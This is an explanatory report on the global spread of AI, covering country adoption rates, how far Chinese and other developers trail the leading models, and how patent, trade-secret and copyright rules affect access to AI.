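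But one company's customers are a poor sample of a country. A low score for Claude may mean that people prefer a cheaper rival. Where a company doesn't offer its service, people may reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which can lead the company to count them in the wrong country. Small countries are especially easy to misjudge. World Bank economists ranked countries by visits to ChatGPT per internet user and found Brunei, Suriname, and St Kitts and Nevis at the top. Misra and colleagues suspect that a few heavy users in tiny populations explain this.

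The most serious gap in the data is China, where Microsoft collects limited data, as it does in Russia and Iran. Its 2025 list of 19 AI services included four from Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot, Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen and Tencent's Xiaowei) but not ByteDance's Doubao or Moonshot AI's Kimi. Misra and colleagues report that the share of Chinese people using AI rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because a person who switched from Doubao to DeepSeek would be counted as a new user.

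An error in the Chinese figure would change the North-South comparison because China has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age population. If the true Chinese figure were ten points higher than Microsoft's estimate, the South's figure would rise by more than two points, and the mid-2026 gap would shrink from 12.6 points to a little over 10.

American companies' own data miss even more of this use. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's 2025 market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, where American services face restrictions or people have limited access to foreign technology. It also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and its weights are open, and Chinese companies such as Huawei have promoted it in Africa. A country's use of Claude or ChatGPT could therefore fall because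 people switched suppliers, even if they were using more AI overall.

### Why the United States ranks 21st

The United States builds the best models, but only 33.0% of its working-age population used AI in the second quarter of 2026, ranking it 21st, according to ifeng's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese report on Microsoft's figures. Canada had passed that level a year earlier. France, which has far fewer leading AI developers, was at 49.6%.

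People in countries that build AI models have little advantage in using them. A teacher in Lyon can open ChatGPT as easily as one in Ohio. The countries at the top of the ranking are mostly rich, well connected and smaller than the United States, and some of their governments have promoted AI heavily. But income and internet access can't explain why the United States ranks below them, because it has plenty of both. Misra and colleagues found that Americans use AI less than people in other countries at similar income levels.

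Microsoft's main explanation is the divide between cities and the countryside. Its *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* puts use at 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones. But few Americans live in rural counties, so even if the whole country had used AI at the metropolitan rate in early 2026, it would have ranked only 19th instead of 21st.

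Distrust may be another reason Americans use AI less than Emiratis. Microsoft cites a 2025 survey by the communications firm Edelman in which about 67% of people in the United Arab Emirates trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. But distrust does not explain why Americans use AI less than the French, since the same survey found that trust in Western Europe was about as low as in the United States. Trust may also contribute to the urban-rural divide, as Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) reported.

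Part of the gap could come from how AI use is measured. Microsoft allows for the number of Apple computers in each country but assumes their owners use AI as often as Windows users do. If heavy AI users in the United States tend to own Macs, the American figure is too low. Mixing some European figures with the world average can't explain the gap, because it would lower the figures for heavy-using countries such as France.

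The exact rank matters little, since only two points separated 19th place from 25th in early 2026. The difference of more than 16 points between the United States and France matters more, and none of these explanations accounts for most of it. That difference also reflects only how many people use AI. Software companies in California may well get more work out of AI than firms anywhere else while most other Americans rarely use it.

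### Fast or slow from here?

So far, AI has reached countries quickly, like other recent technologies, but its use has been uneven, like that of older ones. The share of people who use AI in the Global South is 56% of the share in the North, close to the 53% that WIPO's economists estimated for developing countries' intensity of use across earlier technologies. But the 56% counts users without measuring how much each one uses AI, so the comparison probably makes AI use look more even than it is. If the average user in the South used AI half as much as the average user in the North, total use per person would be 28% of the northern level.

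It is too early to know how much of this gap will last, because growth in AI use has not yet slowed enough to show whether countries with lower use started late or will stay at a lower level permanently. How soon it slows depends on how fast AI spreads through economies, which is disputed, including for rich countries.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. Electricity is a good precedent because factory owners could buy electric motors long before productivity rose much. The large gains came only after they redesigned their factories. By this argument, ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users are weak evidence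 about the future, because signing up for a chatbot requires no redesign.

The best reply is that earlier technologies couldn't help with their own adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under their direction. A sufficiently capable AI system could adapt to an organisation, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to its own use. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) might digitise a hospital's paper records, write the software that connects them to a diagnostic model and teach the staff to use it.

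Sarma and colleagues call the evidence mixed, but most of what they cite is now old. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. A Danish study found very little effect on the labour market up to early 2024. Both are reasons not to rely on users' impressions or adoption figures alone, but they are weak evidence about late 2026 because programmers now use much more capable agents.

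Newer figures from software development support the view that AI is spreading quickly. Microsoft reports that uploads of code changes to GitHub, its platform for storing and sharing software, rose by 78% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Proposed code changes associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. These figures measure activity, not its value, and would also rise if programmers uploaded a lot of poor code. But they suggest that AI has already changed the way many programmers work, far sooner than electricity changed work in factories.

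The dispute is largely about whether AI can do the work that now delays its use. AI can already write software and training materials, and better systems should take over more of the work of restructuring an organisation. But AI can't force a regulator to approve a product or a hospital to accept liability for a mistake, so the argument that adoption will be slow is more convincing for medicine than for programming.

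If AI speeds up its own adoption, countries that already have the infrastructure will probably benefit first, and the gap in use between countries could widen well beyond its present size before it starts to close. An AI agent can help a firm in Singapore rebuild its software this month, but it can't quickly bring electricity or a cheap internet connection to a village in Ethiopia.

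## How far behind the leading AI models are other countries' developers?

Chinese developers are the closest behind those in the United States. In the first half of 2026, their best models trailed the best American ones by roughly four to eight months, though some analysts that year put the gap at a few weeks or considered it closed. Much of the disagreement comes from how analysts convert test scores into months.

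### Turning test scores into months

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems. One benchmark is not enough, because a model can be good at mathematics and poor at programming. Benchmarks also become outdated, and tests that were hard in 2023 are too easy to separate the best models of 2026. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into one scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar scale, which it explained in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026).

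Both scales borrow from item response theory, a method for marking exams that estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. In CAISI's version, a model with capability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty *δ* equals its capability *θ*. CAISI finds the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit all the results, then scales them so that 400 extra points of capability multiply the odds of success by about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

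Epoch calculates the capability lag on each day by taking the best Chinese score and finding the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. China's best model scored below GPT-4 until then, so Epoch counts the lag from GPT-4's release, and it had reached 14 months by May 2024.

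Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model, and then it drops. An estimate made on a release day, when most of the headlines appear, therefore measures the lag at a low point. Epoch estimates that China's lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

### Why the estimates disagree

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Stanford University's annual AI Index also provide estimates. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reported AISI's results, which cover only cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarised Stanford's. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a second Chinese model.

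| Source | Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, in Clark | Open-weight models on cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
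| Stanford, in Caixin Global | Top Chinese and American leaderboard scores, March 2026 | 2.7% |

Stanford's figure looks the most different because it measures a gap in scores rather than time. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on the leaderboard, 2.7% more than the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0. On leaderboards of this kind, people choose the better of two models' answers, and the points predict how often each model will win. A 2.7% lead is about 40 points, so on the usual scale people would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time.

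The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged but shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%. The leaderboard also doesn't show the gap closing over the previous year, since DeepSeek-R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by only 0.4%, or about six points, in February 2025. At most, the result shows that people chatting with the two countries' best models often find them about equally good. The models could still differ greatly on harder work.

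The choice of tests also matters. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's tests included two that developers could not easily have trained on, PortBench for programming and part of ARC-AGI-2 for abstract reasoning.

| Test | Available to the public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
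|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly not | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 32% | 71% |

DeepSeek trailed by 3 to 7 percentage points on the first three tests and by more than 30 on the others. Part of the reason for the difference must be that some public tests have become too easy. When both models score above 95% in mathematics, the test can't show how far apart they are. Developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests, or the answers may have leaked into the training data, but DeepSeek did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public too.

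CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it is less likely to have picked them to make a Chinese model look bad. GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), showed the same pattern a few weeks later. Z.ai placed the model's programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8. The lag estimates in the table that include held-back tests are therefore the better guide to new and difficult work.

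Epoch AI's data suggest that the lag in early 2026 was close to the average of seven months it found for China since 2023. Its average for open-weight models in 2026, which include almost all leading Chinese models, was only four months, but it used a more lenient rule for that figure. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average from four months to six. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the rate Epoch AI found for the frontier since September 2024, about 14 points a year.

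### From Kimi K3 to Fable 5.2

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of web programming. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks.

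*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), calculated K3's lag on two indexes and got different results. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score, which placed it between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March.

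K3 had caught up in some kinds of programming but not in general. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short programming problems and tasks for AI agents, which were K3's strengths. In advanced mathematics, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

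American companies then released several stronger models while Chinese developers released little. In late October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes as K3 with further training. The model ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. According to the Chinese column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), publishing its weights would cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3.

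That narrow gap had widened to 11 to 12 points by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In between, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) gave Fable 5.2 a record ECI score of 174, and Epoch later found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. Fable 5 had scored 160 in June, so the frontier had gained 14 points in five months, which would have taken about a year at its earlier pace.

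Even a good index doesn't capture every difference between models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch graded both models on tasks from its own research. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 percentage points lower than Fable 5.2, although their ECI scores were nearly equal. A lag of a few months on an index could therefore be shorter or longer in a particular job.

France's Mistral is the best-known developer outside China and the United States. Applying Epoch's method to Epoch's published scores puts Mistral Medium 3 about eight months behind the frontier when it came out in May 2025, compared with about five months for China's best model at the time, though Mistral's score was very uncertain. In late October 2026 Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large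 4 model*). The model's size alone doesn't show whether Mistral has narrowed the gap.

American developers can trail too. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reported that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's programming test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two other programming tests. The lag of open-weight models therefore partly reflects which companies choose to publish their weights, as well as China's lag.

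### Models the public can't use

These comparisons mostly leave out models that companies have not released. This matters because the lag depends on when a leading model first reached a given level of capability.

The measured lag can depend heavily on the starting date, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to the model by 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations. Fable 5, which scored about as high, was released to the public on 9 June. If a Chinese company released an equally capable model on 9 December, it would be six months behind Fable 5's public release, eight months behind Mythos Preview's announcement, and nine and a half months behind the date by which Anthropic's staff had access.

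Chinese companies also use their models internally before releasing them, so part of this correction cancels out. The true lag is longer than the lag between public releases only if American companies hold their models back for longer, which they probably do, at least for the strongest ones. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month, and companies have also held models back because of their hacking abilities.

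A model like Mythos also affects the catch-up time, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present level. In July 2026 scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and estimated that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. This was longer than K3's lag at the time, which was about five months, because Mythos was a large jump and Chinese scores were rising more slowly than American ones. The estimate assumes that the earlier trend continues, and its plausible range was about nine to 14 months.

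### How followers keep up

A developer that is behind can try to catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, or using the leader's models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether doing so could make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. These approaches narrow the gap only if followers gain more from them than the leader does.

Published research spreads methods quickly, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. Academics with limited information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI showed in 2024 that models could improve by reasoning at length before answering, several other companies built such models within months. But a follower that learns a method on the day of release may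 still need three months for a new training run. The leaders also read the followers' papers and can inspect their models when the weights are public.

Chinese developers have made their own inventions. DeepSeek developed more efficient ways to train models and handle long texts, and Moonshot credits K3's gains to changes in the model's design. A shortage of computing power may encourage such work, because a company with few chips gains a lot from using them well. But Epoch doubts that followers invent faster than leaders, who have more computing power for testing ideas.

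Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. Evidence on how this affects the gap between countries is thin and mixed. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford findings reported by Caixin Global. This decline could leave more talent in countries that are behind, but it doesn't show that people are taking the leading developers' methods home.

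Distillation is the method most likely to help followers more than leaders, because it uses abilities the leader has already developed. DeepSeek's experiments with its own R1 model give an idea of what distillation can transfer. The company trained smaller models on R1's answers. R1 scored 97% on a mathematics test and 72% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% and 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84% and 34%. The smallest model kept most of R1's mathematical skill but did little better than guessing on the four-option science questions.

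Distillation needs a modest amount of data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, while the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Developers must still run large-scale training by trial and error to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

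Observers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. 佘 replies that Moonshot improved K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defences. This is a weak counterexample, because K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which Moonshot had trained before then, and the company could have kept using any data it already had. But the accusers have commercial or political reasons to emphasize copying, and rapid progress does not prove it. Followers may also improve quickly because the leaders have shown which directions work.

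Falling costs help every developer behind the leaders, including those that copy nothing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Estimates vary a lot between tests, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

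These are the costs of running a model, not of training it. If training costs fell equally fast, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford to train a model as capable as today's best in about 11 months. Training costs may well fall more slowly, because part of the saving in running costs comes from distilling large models into smaller ones, and someone still has to train the large model first.

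### What holds followers back

Computing power is the largest obstacle. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Its spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. Investors have valued the company at many times that amount, so it can raise more money, but American export controls limit the chips it can buy.

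AI companies use most of their research computing power for experiments, many of which fail, rather than for final training runs. Copying the leaders saves a follower some of these experiments but not all. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

However, matching an existing level of capability seems to take far less computation than reaching it first. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5, and scored 148 on the ECI, just below GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

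This helps explain why the lag has stayed at several months instead of growing steadily. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the computing gap had not changed much, and that the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. The capability gap could widen if American data centres grow faster than Chinese ones, or if AI does more of the work of AI research, because the leaders have better models and can run more copies of them. Smuggled or rented chips, or faster progress by Chinese chipmakers, could narrow it.

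### Months behind in building, years behind in using

China's developers were about half a year behind the leading models in mid-2026, while the Global South, in which Microsoft includes China, was about two years behind the North in the share of people using AI. The two lags can differ this much because a country's capability lag depends only on its best developer, so one company with enough chips and a few hundred good researchers can shorten it in a day by releasing a model. The usage lag depends on adoption by millions of people, firms and public offices, and releasing a model doesn't train their staff or connect them to the internet.

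Open weights narrow the gap less than one might expect, because large models still need a lot of memory and can be expensive to run. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but at one byte per parameter it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, well over a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has. A hospital in Addis Ababa may therefore be legally allowed to run a near-frontier model but lack the hardware to do so. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task, about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost only $0.04 per task, but it was a weaker model.

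Users who run smaller models on their own hardware get new capabilities later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. A hospital with a good desktop computer could therefore run a model about as capable as the best models of a year earlier, but it would still have to reorganise its work around the model.

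## How do intellectual property rules change who gets AI, and when?

Stronger intellectual property rights can slow the spread of a technology or speed it up. A patent owner can charge high prices or refuse to license an invention, which keeps it from people who would otherwise copy it. But bringing a product to a new country costs money, and a company has less reason to spend it if rivals can sell copies as soon as there is demand.

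Medicines provide the best evidence on which effect is larger. To sell a drug in each new country, a company has to win approval, arrange distribution and teach doctors about the drug, but a competent chemist can often copy the molecule.

### Patents and the arrival of new drugs

In *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (2016), Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman traced 642 drugs, first sold between 1983 and 2002, across up to 76 countries. They counted a drug as launched in a country when its active ingredient first appeared there, whether the inventor or an imitator sold it. Ten years after its first launch, a typical drug was available in only about 41% of the countries. Lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, reached Egypt 12 years after its American approval, and a delay that long was not exceptional.

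Countries with long patents got drugs sooner, but they also tended to be richer. To separate the two, the economists modelled the chance that a company launches a drug at time *t*, given that nobody has launched it there yet:

*h* = *αt*^(*α* − 1) × e^(*xβ*)

Here *t* is the time since the drug's first launch anywhere, *x* describes the country's laws, income and population, and *β* measures the effect of each. The estimate of *α* is about 0.61. Because this is below one, the chance of a launch falls over time, which is consistent with companies losing interest as a patent has fewer years left.

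In this model, a law with effect *β* multiplies the waiting time by e^(−*β*/*α*). For patents on the drug itself lasting 18 years or more, the simplest version gives *β* = 0.335, so the wait is 0.58 times as long, or 42% shorter. Cockburn and colleagues report a 55% reduction because they read *β*/*α* directly as a percentage, an approximation that works only for small effects. Their later simulations use the exact formula and more control variables:

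| Country's rules | All countries, standard estimate | Low-income countries, standard estimate | All countries, adjusted estimate | Low-income countries, adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patents or price controls | 4.6 years | 8.9 years | 4.6 years | 8.9 years |
| Long patents on the drug | 3.2 years | 6.1 years | 1.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Strong price controls | 6.0 years | 11.4 years | 10.3 years | 19.8 years |

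The figures are the predicted times until companies have launched a quarter of new drugs. Governments don't choose patent laws at random, so for the adjusted estimates the economists predicted each country's laws from features of its politics, such as how hard it is for a government to change policy. They then used only those predictions to estimate the effect. This works if those features don't influence drug launches in any other way, which is debatable, since companies may prefer politically stable countries anyway. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size, with estimates ranging from a 31% to a 69% shorter wait.

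Weaker protection also helped in some cases. Between 1971 and 2005, India granted short patents on ways of making a drug but not on the drug itself, so local firms could sell the same molecule if they made it another way. Such rules shortened the predicted wait by about a quarter, although only a handful of countries had them. Short patents on the drug itself had no clear effect, probably because approval usually comes about ten years after the patent application.

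The results were similar when the economists left out rich countries, although critics of strong patents in poor countries might have expected a difference. The study measures availability, and the policies that speed up launches also tend to raise prices, so an earlier launch doesn't mean that more patients can afford the drug.

### What changed after TRIPS

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), concluded in 1994, committed World Trade Organization members to minimum standards, including 20-year patents that cover medicines. Poorer countries had more time to comply, and economists have used the different compliance dates to compare countries before and after the change.

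Cockburn and colleagues summarise several of these studies. Delgado, Kyle and McGahan found that compliance with TRIPS was associated with more trade in goods that depend heavily on intellectual property, but the increase was smaller for medicines than for information technology. Kyle and Qian studied drug sales in 59 countries and found that patented drugs sold in larger quantities and at modestly higher prices, with a smaller price difference in poorer countries. Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal found that prices in India rose by only 3% to 6% on average and the quantity sold changed little. These results don't support the worst fears about TRIPS, but India could also cap drug prices directly, so they are a poor guide to what patents would do in a country that can't.

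Evidence on the transfer of know-how comes mostly from multinational companies. Branstetter, Fisman and Foley (2006), in *Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer*, examined what foreign affiliates of American companies paid their parents for technology. The study covered reforms in 16 countries between 1982 and 1999, some of them before TRIPS. Royalty payments rose by more than 30% among affiliates whose parents relied heavily on patents. These affiliates also spent more on research, which suggests that they received more technology rather than just paying higher prices for the same technology.

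Those transfers stayed inside the companies, so they don't show that local competitors learned anything. *Intellectual Property Rights, Imitation, and Foreign Direct Investment* (Branstetter, Fisman and colleagues, 2007) presents a theoretical model in which stronger protection leads companies in rich countries to move production to the reforming country, which speeds up its industrial development. A country that already has capable imitators has more to lose from such a reform than one without them.

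The drug model fits chatbots poorly, because launching one in another country costs so little that the developer needs no exclusive right to make it worthwhile. It fits the diagnostic system for Ethiopian hospitals better. Someone would have to pay for local trials, Amharic data and regulatory approval, and if the system used an open-weight model, a competitor could offer much the same product once the first company had persuaded the ministry. A temporary exclusive right might bring the system to Ethiopia sooner, but public money for the trials might do the same without the higher price that comes with exclusivity.

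### Patents rarely stop anyone from building a model

Google has held an American patent on the transformer since 2019, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all built their businesses on that design. Patents do little to restrict AI models, partly because American courts reject patents on abstract ideas and European law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patentability. An inventor can still patent a specific technical application, but a rival can often get a similar result another way.

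Patents on AI methods are also hard to enforce. Companies train models in private, so a patent owner may never find out which methods a competitor used. A patent applies only in the countries that granted it, and training can take place elsewhere. Large technology companies own many patents that they could use against one another, which discourages them from suing first. Patents may matter more for chips and the machines that make them, because a rival can buy a chip and take it apart.

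### Ideas cross borders quickly, but few countries build on them

New patents cite earlier ones, so economists can use citations to trace how technical knowledge spreads. Among inventions that received a foreign citation, the first came after an average of about 2.8 years in the early 1970s and less than two years by 2020, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026). WIPO calls this a halving, which would put the 2020 figure at about 1.4 years. In 1988, the first foreign citation took 12% longer than the first domestic one. The gap fell to about 5% in the early 2010s and had almost disappeared by 2020, although citation data for recent years are incomplete.

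Knowledge can still reach some countries later than others. The average time to the first foreign citation can fall even if most countries remain slow, because it only measures how quickly the fastest country reacts. WIPO also found that American applicants cite American inventions twice as fast as German or Chinese applicants do, and three times as fast as Japanese or South Korean applicants.

A second measure tracks what WIPO's economists call breakthroughs, meaning patents that combine two categories of technology for the first time. In 1985, for example, Harvard patented a mouse engineered to develop cancer, the first patent to combine gene isolation with injecting material into animals. Seoul National University used the same combination in 1996 for a diabetic mouse. American patents reused 70% of Chinese breakthroughs within five years, while Chinese patents reused about 5% of American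 ones in that time and 28% within 20 years. American patents reused Indian breakthroughs after an average of three years, compared with 11 years for Indian patents.

WIPO attributes these differences to countries' ability to understand and adapt new knowledge, which depends on education, research and institutions. That is plausible, but a country that files few patents will show little reuse even if its engineers are very capable. The breakthrough data also end in 2015 and include years when China filed far fewer patents than it does now. Chinese patents cited 8% of the internationally cited American inventions from 1991 to 2000 and 64% of those from 2011 to 2020. The 5% figure therefore poorly describes Chinese companies today, especially in AI, where they trail by months.

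The findings are more relevant to countries with little research of their own. African patents have reused only 5% of American breakthroughs, however long the delay. Scrapping AI patents would do little for a country like Ethiopia, which would still need researchers and computing power to build a model from published ideas.

### Why developers prefer secrecy

AI companies protect their most valuable work mainly by hiding it. A patent on a training method would reveal the method and expire after 20 years, whereas a trade secret lasts as long as it stays secret. Secrecy suits model weights especially well because customers can use a hosted model without receiving them. Copyright may not cover the weights, since an automated process sets them, not a human author.

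Trade secret law protects a method less than a patent does. It forbids theft and breaches of confidence, but a rival may use the same method if its engineers discover it independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. Departing staff may also take their general skills with them. California does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, so know-how can move between companies there within weeks, although copying a confidential file remains illegal. Chinese law allows such contracts for up to two years if the employer pays compensation.

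TRIPS requires countries to protect trade secrets, but owners' chances of winning a case vary by country. American courts can make a defendant hand over large numbers of internal documents before trial. Courts in China and much of continental Europe usually order less disclosure, so an owner may suspect theft without being able to prove it. In 2019 China made such cases easier for owners by shifting more of the burden of proof to the accused company once the owner presents initial evidence. In 2025 a Beijing court used unfair competition law to protect the structure and parameters of a model that turned people's pictures into cartoons.

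Criminal law works best when prosecutors can arrest the suspect. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer living in California, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure. If a thief is already abroad, American prosecutors depend on another government's cooperation. Civil courts can sometimes award damages for sales abroad, though damages can't make stolen model weights secret again. In 2024 an American appeals court allowed Motorola to recover damages for foreign sales by Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had used stolen Motorola code, because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows.

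### Which countries let developers train on copyrighted work?

Some countries have passed exceptions to copyright that let developers copy works for training, while the United States mostly leaves the question to judges.

| Jurisdiction | What the law allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Copying for data analysis, including by companies, since 2019 | The purpose must not be to enjoy the work's expression, and the copying must not unreasonably harm the owner |
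| Singapore | Copying for computational analysis, including by companies, since 2021 | The developer needs lawful access to the work, but contracts can't remove the exception |
| European Union | Text and data mining by anyone with lawful access, under a 2019 directive | Owners can opt out, except when research organisations and cultural institutions copy for scientific research |
| United States | Whatever a court accepts as fair use | Judges weigh the purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market |

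The first American rulings on language models came in June 2025, and Contreras (2026) summarises how they differ. In a case against Anthropic, the judge held that training on books was fair use but building a general library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, which The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh ‘Fair Use’* describes as the largest known copyright payout in American history. In a case against Meta, another judge thought training would usually infringe copyright because a model could flood the market with similar works. Meta still won, because the authors had not presented enough evidence of that harm.

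The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer on 29 September 2026. The start-up ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers, using about 25,000 memos as training data. Contractors had written the memos using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' database Westlaw. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held for the court that this was not fair use, because ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete directly with it.

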